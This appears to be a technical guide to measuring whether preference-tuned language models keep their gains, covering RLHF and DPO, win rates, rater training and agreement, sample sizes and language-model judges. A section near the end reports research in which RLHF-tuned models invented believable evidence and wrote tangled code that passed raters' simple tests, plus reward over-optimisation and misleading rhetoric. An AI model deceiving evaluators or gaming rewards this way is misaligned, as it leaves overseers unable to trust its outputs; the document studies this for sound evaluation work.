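# Evaluating whether RLHF-tuned language models keep their alignment on instruction following and summarisation

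## What preference tuning changes and what it means to keep the gain

Preference tuning is a stage in training large language models. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to give the kind of answer people choose. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Preference tuning is needed because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next piece of text, so a model with no other training treats a question as text to continue. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. A model that had also gone through post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, answered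 in two sentences and stopped.

The improvement can be large. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the untuned GPT-3 with 175 billion. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tuned a summariser that also had 1.3 billion parameters. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

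In this setting, "alignment" means only agreement with the raters' preferences. Ouyang and colleagues were explicit that their raters were mostly their own contractors and researchers, and did not claim that this group represented human values at large. A model keeps its alignment if those raters, or people like them, would still recognise the improvement.

### The training pipeline

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. It trains the model to imitate example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote the examples, and the set held some 13,000 prompts. Stiennon and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses of imitation. The training objective penalises an invented fact no differently from an unusual synonym, and it pushes the model to copy poor examples along with good ones.

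Next, developers sample several answers to the same prompt and ask people which they prefer. They use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The formula predicts an even split when two answers have equal scores. It predicts that the higher-scoring answer is chosen 73% of the time with a one-point lead and 88% with a two-point lead. Training adjusts the scores to fit these predictions to the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues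 (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization*. An evaluator should therefore read little into a higher average reward on one set of prompts than on another.

In the reinforcement-learning stage the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm does not maximise r alone. Stiennon and colleagues used

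R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ]

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, and q is the probability under the reference model, the model as it stood before preference tuning. Averaged over the model's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a measure of how far tuning has moved the model, here written K. Training thus seeks a high average reward minus β times K. A large β holds the model near its starting point and a small β lets it chase reward. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set β to 0.05. At that value, an answer that has become twenty times more probable than it was costs the model 0.05 × log 20, or 0.15 points of reward, which is a mild charge: a reward lead of 0.15 predicts only a 54–46 split among raters.

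According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty stops the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. *Back to Basics* (2024), a study of simpler algorithms for the same training stage, reports that the text loses coherence without the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known result that the model that best trades reward against K gives each answer a probability proportional to q(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging this gives the reward as β · log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so developers can put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the model on the recorded pairs,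 raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO still needs a reference model and a β, so an evaluator can measure the trained model's drift in the same way.

Few current models stop after three stages. Lambert describes today's post-training as many rounds of SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Some laboratories then distil several specialist models into a single model, which learns from their outputs. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with SFT, continues with six rounds of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and ends with RLHF. They put RLHF last because its reward is the easiest to game. They add that this order does not protect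 earlier gains, since every later stage updates the same parameters.

### Why summaries and instructions

A reader can check each statement in a summary against the source and count those it doesn't support. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found invented material in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. A faithful summary can still be bad if it leaves out important points, and someone must judge which points are important. Stiennon and colleagues chose summarisation partly because they doubted that summary quality could be measured without human judgment. They judged summaries of fewer than 48 tokens by how well they conveyed the original post to a reader who saw nothing else.

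Unlike summaries, responses to instructions often have no source text to be checked against. Of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI's early models, 45.6% asked for free generation of text and 11.2% for brainstorming, while only 4.2% asked for summarisation. A short story about a bear at the beach, for example, has no source to compare it with. But the user may also add "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", which a few lines of code can check. Prompts often mix these two kinds of demand, and a model may keep meeting the checkable ones while getting worse at the rest, or the reverse. Raters also seldom wrote the prompt themselves, so they have to guess what the user wanted.

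Three collections of data recur in this research:

- Reddit TL;DR: 123,169 posts with summaries by their own authors, plus 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, as Stiennon and colleagues filtered and released them.
- CNN/DailyMail: news articles with short highlights, the usual test of whether a summariser tuned on Reddit posts can handle another kind of text.
- AlpacaFarm: 42,000 instructions, split into parts for SFT, preference collection, reinforcement learning and validation, with a separate test set of 805 from five public sources, by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*.

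### Four questions about keeping the gain

Someone who reports that a model "kept its alignment" may be answering any of four questions. Does the gain from preference tuning hold on new kinds of input? Does it hold as optimisation against the same reward continues? Does it hold after developers train the model further on something else? And what did the tuning make worse?

A model can do well on unfamiliar text and still get worse with too much preference tuning. Stiennon and colleagues' summarisers, tuned only on Reddit posts, wrote news summaries almost as good as those of a model of the same size trained on news. But when the team optimised models harder against an early version of their reward model, people's ratings rose and then fell while the predicted ratings kept climbing, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

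Losses have to be tested for separately, because a preference score will not show them. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs, yet it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss of other abilities an "alignment tax". Kirk and colleagues found that their RLHF models beat the SFT models on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied output. When they sampled many summaries of one post, the RLHF summaries resembled each other far more than the SFT summaries did. Someone who wants twenty different drafts will notice this, though a user who reads only one summary will not.

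Survival under later training is the least documented of the four. Researchers usually stop training their models after preference tuning, and RLHF is the final stage in the Amazon recipe, so there is no later training that could reduce its gains.

### Win rate and generalisation gap

The basic measurement is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a rater prefers the model's answer to a specified opponent's. The opponent may be a stored reference answer, as in Kirk and colleagues' work, or a fixed model. Dubois and colleagues used OpenAI's Davinci003, and Ouyang and colleagues used their largest SFT model because its performance was near the middle of the models they compared. A win rate of 50% means only parity with that opponent. The same 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3 and 71% against GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt.

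The generalisation gap is the score on inputs like the training data minus the score on inputs of another kind. A small gap is often a good sign, but it can mislead, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) show in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, on Reddit summaries and tested it on Reddit and news. A language model judged its outputs against the stored summaries.

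| Model | Reddit win rate | News win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| After SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| After SFT and DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| After SFT and PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |

DPO and PPO both raised the news score by more than 20 points over SFT, although DPO had the worst gap of the four and PPO the best. PPO's gap is negative in large part because its score fell 15 points on Reddit, the text it was trained on. The researchers attribute that fall partly to forgetting and unstable training. The untuned model already had a gap of 29 points, so DPO cannot have introduced most of its own 31.8-point gap.

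Part of any such gap comes from the reference summaries the model is compared against. Reddit users wrote one set and news editors the other, and the two may not be equally hard to beat. Stiennon and colleagues' raters preferred the first three sentences of a CNN/DailyMail article to its reference summary. An evaluator should report both scores alongside the gap, as well as the same two scores for the model before preference tuning.

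### Retained share

For training that comes later, the useful quantity is the part of the original gain that remains:

retained share = (later score − score before tuning) / (score after tuning − score before tuning)

In an invented example, a model wins 40% of comparisons before preference tuning and 65% after it. Its developers then train it on legal documents, and its win rate falls to 60%. The retained share is (60 − 40) / (65 − 40) = 20/25 = 0.8, so four fifths of the gain remains. A value of 0 means the gain is gone, and a negative value means the model is now worse than before preference tuning.

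The retained share is sometimes above 1, which deserves some suspicion. The Amazon recipe gives an example, though its instruction-following stage took its reward from a language-model judge with a rubric, not from human preferences. On IFBench, a test of checkable constraints, the score was 63.8 before that stage, 77.8 after it and 76.9 in the finished model four stages later, a retained share of 0.94. On Multi-challenge, a test of longer conversations, the scores were 31.1, 55.8 and 65.8, a retained share of 1.4. The later stages evidently taught the model something that raises its Multi-challenge score, and because the ratio measures only the net change, this new learning may hide a loss of the old.

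All three scores in the formula must come from the same test. If an evaluator uses the news score of the DPO model above as the "later" score and takes the other two from Reddit, the retained share is slightly below zero, even though DPO clearly helped on news. When the input changes, the fair comparison is between the DPO model's gains over the SFT model on each test. Those gains are 22.0 points on news and 30.3 on Reddit, a ratio of about 0.73.

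### What to fix before measuring

Each of these numbers depends on choices that an evaluator can unintentionally bias towards the result they hope for. The evaluator should record those choices before seeing any scores.

The choice of baseline matters most when measuring how much of the gain a model keeps. In Dubois and colleagues' human evaluation, the pretrained model won 6.5% of comparisons, the SFT model 44.3% and the PPO model 55.1%, so preference tuning added 10.8 points. If later training returned the model to 44.3%, all of that gain would be lost. The retained share would be 0 measured from the SFT model, but 37.8/48.6, or 0.78, measured from the pretrained model, which would make the loss look modest.

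Sampling settings can change a score as much as training does. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. When Rafailov and colleagues compared a PPO summariser's outputs at temperatures 1 and 0, people preferred the temperature 1 output only 17% of the time. Length limits also affect scores. In AlpacaFarm, ChatGPT won 61% of simulated comparisons when its prompt asked for fewer than 1,000 characters and 89% without that limit, though the simulated rater was slightly different.

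Both the test prompts and the wording of the judge's prompt need to stay fixed. Ouyang and colleagues took test prompts only from customers who had contributed nothing to training, and noted that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The judge's wording changed the winner when Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare DPO summaries with PPO summaries. DPO won 47% of comparisons when GPT-4 was asked which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when it was also asked which was more concise. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time.

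Even with everything fixed, the retained share is a fragile number when the original gain is small, because the gain is its denominator. Dubois and colleagues report errors of about 1.7 points on each human win rate, roughly one standard error for 805 comparisons. If the three scores carry independent errors of size s, the error of the retained share S is approximately

s · √(1 + S² + (1 − S)²) / gain

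In the invented case, where the gain is 25 points, this gives 0.8 ± 0.09. With AlpacaFarm's real gain of 10.8 points, a share of 0.8 would have an error of 0.2, so an evaluator could not tell it from full retention. With a gain of 5 points, the error would be 0.44. Using the same prompts for all three scores usually reduces the error because some of the random variation cancels, and using four times as many prompts halves the error.

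Teams tend to keep the checkpoint with the highest score, which biases that score upward because part of it is luck. The model will then seem to get worse at the next measurement, even if nobody has changed it. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

It is not worth computing the share of a gain that survives later training when the gain itself is uncertain. Expert iteration, which trains a model on its own best-scoring answers, took the AlpacaFarm model from 44.3% to 45.7% with human raters. That gain of 1.4 points has an error of about 2.4 points, so more comparisons are needed to show that the model improved at all.

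## Collecting and reading human preference ratings

More comparisons reduce the random error in a win rate, but they don't help if the raters have misunderstood the task. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early project that tuned summarisers with freelance raters, each rater chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, and that choice matched a researcher's only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The researchers thought the resulting summaries were fairly poor, even though the raters thought they were good. Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that project, responded with a much more careful rating procedure, which OpenAI's later work on InstructGPT and on book summaries borrowed from.

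### Writing criteria and training raters

Stiennon and colleagues first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few raters and talked through the disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. They wrote a separate version for news articles that gave less weight to flowing sentences, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points.

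The instructions given to raters determine what a "preference" is, so anyone who repeats a rating months later needs to use the same ones. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Win rates from these two sets of instructions are not comparable.

New raters on the summarisation project did a paid trial on a shared set of posts. For some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. More recent protocols screen raters in a similar way, on a smaller scale. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following, gave 50 candidates ten pairs, each with an easily recognised winner, required nine correct answers, and took on 16 people. In *Response drift across frontier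 large language models* (2026), raters discussed five practice questions as a group and had to reach 80% agreement with expert ratings before they could start.

Test pairs in which one answer is obviously better screen out careless raters. A test of agreement with the researchers also screens out people with different tastes, so the win rate then reflects the researchers' preferences more than the public's. Stiennon and colleagues accepted this and defined a good summary by their own judgment. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data and taken no screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group, so screening was apparently not needed for agreement. A second group like this is still useful for the final evaluation, because a tuned model may have learned the particular tastes of the people who labelled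 its training data.

### Comparisons or separate scores

Stiennon and colleagues' raters compared two summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. They separately scored single summaries from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A summary with anything that wasn't in the post could score at most 5 for accuracy.

The separate scores are useful when two summaries fail in different ways. In one post, a woman was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary said she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she had never said. The other correctly said she was afraid of crying and offending her mother-in-law, but it left out most of her situation. Four raters preferred the first summary and three the second, but the vote alone doesn't show that the first failed on accuracy and the second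 on coverage.

The scores also show what preference tuning improved. The larger feedback model, with 6.7 billion parameters, got a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, against 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the human-written references. It beat the SFT model on every dimension, with the largest gain in coverage. An evaluator who collects these scores before and after later training can see which gains were lost.

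An overall preference rating can also hide factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of raters score answers for overall quality while another group marked ten kinds of error. They then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source did.

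Separate scores also have a weakness, because a rater's impression of one quality affects their scores for the others. Hosking and colleagues sometimes paired a normal answer with an answer to a different prompt. Raters preferred the normal answer more than 97% of the time. They also marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, although answering the wrong prompt does not make a statement false. Having different people judge accuracy and overall quality, as this team did, at least stops a rater's overall score from affecting the accuracy score.

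### Blinding and shuffling

Raters should not know which model wrote an answer. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. For the same reason, the raters who checked that study's scores did not know the model, what its user had heard about it, or an automatic judge's score.

The order in which raters see the answers also matters. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites an experiment in which shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings took the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none mentioned position as a reason. The simplest remedy is to shuffle the answers separately for each rater, as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) did. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a Latin square, a schedule that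 puts each model in each position equally often.

Stiennon and colleagues also had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post. Someone who has already read the post can fill the gaps in a vague summary without noticing them.

### Agreement between raters

Most comparisons in the summarisation project went to a single rater, but 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the team could measure agreement. On pairs of summaries from the smaller SFT model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The difference between these rates is within the error, so raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, and most of the remaining disagreement came from the difficulty of the task. Instruction following looks no easier.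 In *HREF*, people agreed with the other raters 67.0% of the time on average, and between 59.5% and 74.3% depending on the kind of instruction.

Two raters who tossed coins would agree half the time, so these percentages overstate how far the raters agree beyond chance. Measures such as Krippendorff's alpha rescale agreement so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With two equally common verdicts, 73% agreement is about 0.46 on such a scale. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* reports an alpha of 0.47 for five people who rated 120 pairs of answers, after the team dropped a sixth rater who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner.

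Disagreement between raters pulls win rates towards 50%. Suppose that every pair has one better answer, that all pairs are equally hard and that raters make mistakes independently. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, each finds the better answer 84% of the time. A model that gives the better answer in 60% of pairs will then win only 56.8% of the votes. With a second group of raters who agree only 65% of the time, the same model will win 55.5%. An evaluator comparing the two results would think that the model had lost a fifth of its lead over 50%.

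Stiennon and colleagues checked for such shifts by including comparisons of SFT summaries with reference summaries in most batches. Neither side of that comparison changed over time, so a change in the win rate would have meant that the raters had changed, but the win rate stayed roughly constant.

Preference tuning can make rating harder. Raters agreed 70.8% of the time on pairs of summaries from the larger SFT model, but 60.4% of the time on pairs from the larger feedback model. The second figure has an error of almost 6 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, raters are likely to disagree more when comparing two late checkpoints of a tuned model than when comparing a tuned model with an untuned one.

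### Combining the votes

Taking the majority of three votes raised the raters' agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. For estimating a win rate, however, it is usually better to collect the extra votes on new prompts, because votes on the same pair are correlated. If m people judge each pair and their votes have correlation ρ, the variance of the win rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent votes. With three votes per pair and a correlation of 0.46, that factor is 1.92, so 1,500 votes on 500 pairs give about the same precision as 780 independent votes. Ignoring this clustering makes the reported confidence interval too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such clustered errors.

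Evaluators also need a rule for counting ties. If a model has 40 wins, 30 losses and 30 ties, its win rate is 57% without the ties, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, and 40% if ties count as losses. Any of these rules may be defensible, as long as it stays the same across checkpoints.

### How many comparisons are enough

A win rate p from n independent comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and its 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. With 500 comparisons and a win rate of 55%, the interval is 55% ± 4.4 percentage points, which only just excludes 50%. Published error bars may be narrower than this. Those in Stiennon and colleagues' charts show one standard error, so a reader has to double them to get roughly a 95% interval.

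Comparing two checkpoints takes more votes because both win rates have errors. For win rates near 50%, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · 2 · 0.25 / d²

comparisons, where d is the difference to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really is of size d. For a difference of 5 points, n is about 1,570 per checkpoint, or 3,140 comparisons in all. A 10-point difference needs only a quarter as many.

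This calculation assumes that the two checkpoints answer different prompts. Using the same prompts helps because some are easy for both checkpoints, for example where the reference summary is poor. In an invented case, two checkpoints each summarise the same 600 posts, and raters compare the summaries with the same references. Checkpoint A wins 330 times and B 300 times, a difference of 5 points. Both win on 210 posts, so A alone wins on 120 and B alone on 90. If the evaluator treats the results as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, and the difference could easily be chance. If the evaluator computes it post by post, the standard error is 2.4 points, and the difference just passes the usual 5% threshold. The correlation between the two sets of results is 0.3 here, so pairing reduces the required number of prompts by 30%, from 1,570 to about 1,100. *evalci*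 (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a power calculation that accounts for this correlation.

Raters can also compare the checkpoints directly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two checkpoints that win 50% and 55% against a common opponent would split their direct comparisons 45–55, and about 785 votes would detect that with 80% power. But a direct comparison gives no score for the model as it was before preference tuning, and that score is needed to calculate the retained share.

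Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives n ≈ 2.63/δ² as the number of decisive votes needed to test a single win rate against 50% with 90% power, where δ is the distance from 50%. A 5-point margin takes about 1,050 votes. Lee advises estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In Lee's example, a 56% win rate in a 50-vote pilot implies a need for 731 votes. But the standard error of that pilot is 7 points, so the true margin could be far larger or zero. A pilot can show that a difference is huge, but when planning for a small one, it is safer to start from the smallest difference that would change a decision.

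Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equal, which matters when testing whether a gain has lasted. If two checkpoints each win half of a separate set of 500 comparisons, the 95% interval for their difference is ±6.2 points. More than half of a gain like AlpacaFarm's 10.8 points could disappear without the test detecting it. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, then check that the interval excludes anything larger.

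### Length and confident tone

Raters tend to reward some features of an answer whether or not they make it better, and length is the best studied. Stiennon and colleagues limited it from the start by using posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but their feedback models learned to write near the upper end. To estimate the effect, the team fitted a logistic regression to the human votes, which in essence is

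log-odds that summary 1 wins = a₁ − a₂ + c · log(length₁ / length₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two models and c is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal gives an adjusted win rate. The adjustment took about 5 points off the feedback models' win rates against the references. This is a modest part of the smaller feedback model's 18-point lead over the much larger SFT model. The larger feedback model still won about 65% after the adjustment. At that size, length explained about a third of its lead over the SFT model.

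Adjusting for length probably removes some real improvement along with the bias, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage is a merit. Reporting both the adjusted and unadjusted figures lets readers decide how much they value brevity.

Surprising votes deserve a closer look before anyone attributes them to length. Raters preferred the first three sentences of news articles to the reference summaries, and the extra length of those sentences explained much of the preference, but not all of it. When Stiennon and colleagues read the 20 most lopsided cases, the raters turned out to be right. In 13 cases the reference had left out a key point, often because the editor had written for someone who had already seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article.

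Confidence is harder to adjust for. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or with authority, then compared the errors that crowdworkers marked with those the researchers found themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors and misstatements of the source, especially in assertive answers. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't prove bias, since good answers may sound more confident, but the missed errors are stronger evidence of it. Llama 2 Chat also sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. It was the only model in this experiment known to have been tuned by its developers with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, so this is only weak evidence that preference tuning produces the tone.

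### Raters who disagree, and raters who have no firm view

Raters can disagree without any of them making a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Averaging their votes gives a win rate that doesn't measure any one quality. The evaluator can fix this by asking a clearer question. If raters understand the question in the same way and still disagree because they value different things, the evaluator should report the groups separately, since more votes will not resolve the disagreement.

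Other raters have no stable view and answer only because the form requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting this by repeating some items in a later session, rewording others without changing their meaning, and randomising the order. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm are probably less stable than most. The researchers think that people have firmer preferences when one answer is clearly better, which is true of many comparisons of summaries. Repeated items will not detect a rater who consistently reads "helpful" in an unintended way.

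A rater's fluent explanation of a choice is poor evidence for that choice. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of chatbot answers and justify their choices on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. The raters failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many wrote plausible reasons for preferring the answer they had rejected. This doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary, because the page gave no second answer to compare with. Wu recommends asking raters to state their criteria before they choose.

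### Errors that raters cannot see

Preference tuning would cause a more serious problem if it taught a model to make its mistakes convincing. Human win rates would then rise even though the model's answers had not improved, and adding more raters would not help. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known correct answers.

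In the reading task, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers tuned it with PPO against one of two reward models. They trained one reward model on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, a second model received a reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

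The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF for 250 questions per task, without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgments. No one saw the same question twice.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
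|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in question difficulty cannot explain the rise. Laziness cannot explain it either, because the readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. The tuned reading model invented more believable evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The tuned programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own simple tests.

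The human measurements look sound, but in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the training code and found what they consider major bugs. According to their detailed account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the code cut the passages to 482 tokens, so the model usually lacked the text it needed to determine the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full passage for both model and reward model, accuracy rose along with reward.

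That partial replication did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward or the programming experiment, where the code had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. When the critics put the truncation back into their new setup, accuracy fell well below the full-passage version, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must therefore also have affected the result. Wen and colleagues replied that truncation is common in practice, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

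The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF misleads people, and better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward can use the source. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a related side effect in another setting. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and technically true but misleading statements also became more common on a marketplace task.

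An evaluator can test for the problem by adapting Wen and colleagues' measure. Raters judge the model's outputs from before and after tuning, which experts have already checked without a time limit, and the evaluator counts how many of the wrong ones the raters approve. The errors should be the model's own, since planted errors may be easier to spot than those that survived training. The risk is smaller for a 40-token summary of a Reddit post, which a rater can check line by line, than for a summary of a long report that raters don't have time to read.

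## Using a language model as judge in place of human raters

Detecting a 5-point difference between two checkpoints takes about 3,000 human votes, which is more than most teams can collect each time they retrain a model. Using a language model as the judge is far cheaper. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, paid about $157 for more than 50,000 judge responses. But their five judges ranked the same models differently, so an evaluator has to check whether a particular judge can replace human raters on the task at hand.

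### Running a judged comparison

The evaluator collects answers to the same prompts from the model and from a fixed opponent. Han and Kim took theirs from Chatbot Arena. They gave the judge the user's request and the two answers, without model names, and asked which answer better served the request. The judge could write up to three sentences of justification and had to end with a line naming A, B or a tie, which a program then read. For summaries, the prompt should also include the source text and spell out the criteria. When Rafailov and colleagues added concision to the question, their judge picked a different winner.

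The judge sees each pair of answers twice, with their order swapped the second time. Han and Kim counted a win only when the judge chose the same answer both times, and treated every other outcome as a tie. In a hypothetical test with 400 prompts, the judge picks the tuned model in both orders 190 times and the opponent in both orders 130 times, leaving 80 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the tuned model's win rate is (190 + 40)/400, or 57.5%.

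Some benchmarks use a finer scale. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page describes a set of 500 prompts for which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 and gives one of five verdicts. AlpacaEval, built on the 805 AlpacaFarm test instructions, uses the probability that the judge assigns to each answer.

Language model judges are more repeatable than people, though not perfectly. When Han and Kim had each model judge 500 pairs two more times, all three results matched on 100% of pairs for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and on 81% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Companies also retire their models, so an evaluator should record the judge's exact version and settings and keep all the answers it judged. If the judge has to change between two measurements, the new one should rejudge the old answers, because win rates from different judges are not comparable.

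### Checking the judge against people

A judge that works on one kind of text may fail on another, so the evaluator needs human labels on a sample of outputs from the models being compared. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) tried 18 models as replacements for human raters on 20 datasets. Replacement was justified in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each model. On one dataset every judge passed their test, and on four none did.

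A judge's agreement with human raters means little unless it is compared with how well the raters agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge that checked answers for undesirable behaviour agreed with human raters 86.7% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found a similarly small gap for a judge that classified how models respond to users who disagree with them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.52 between judge and human and 0.54 between two humans.

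The judge's agreement with human raters must be calculated in the same way as the raters' agreement with each other. The judge in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) seemed to agree with people better than they agreed with each other. The likely reason is that the team compared the judge with the average of three ratings, in which individual errors partly cancel, but compared the raters with each other one at a time.

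Even a fair comparison can hide a judge's errors on clear cases. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, when both human coders chose the same one of four labels, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the labels into two raised the figure to 85.2%. The two similar kappas did not show that the judge was reliable with two labels but not with four.

Omar and colleagues turned the comparison into a formal test:

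1. Draw a random sample of items and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one label per item with the judge's.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha with and without the replacement.
4. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus alpha).

On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, human alpha was 0.60, so the allowed loss was 0.04. Replacing one label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.65, while GPT-5.6 Terra's lowered it to 0.54. On MultiPref, a set of human preferences between model answers, human alpha was only 0.28. Gemini raised it to 0.33 and GPT lowered it to 0.24. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a judge passed. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because a judge can then pass without having learned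 much about what people prefer. An earlier version of the test, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the judge with each rater in turn and requires it to do as well as at least half of them, after an allowance for its lower cost. This version needs the same raters to label every item.

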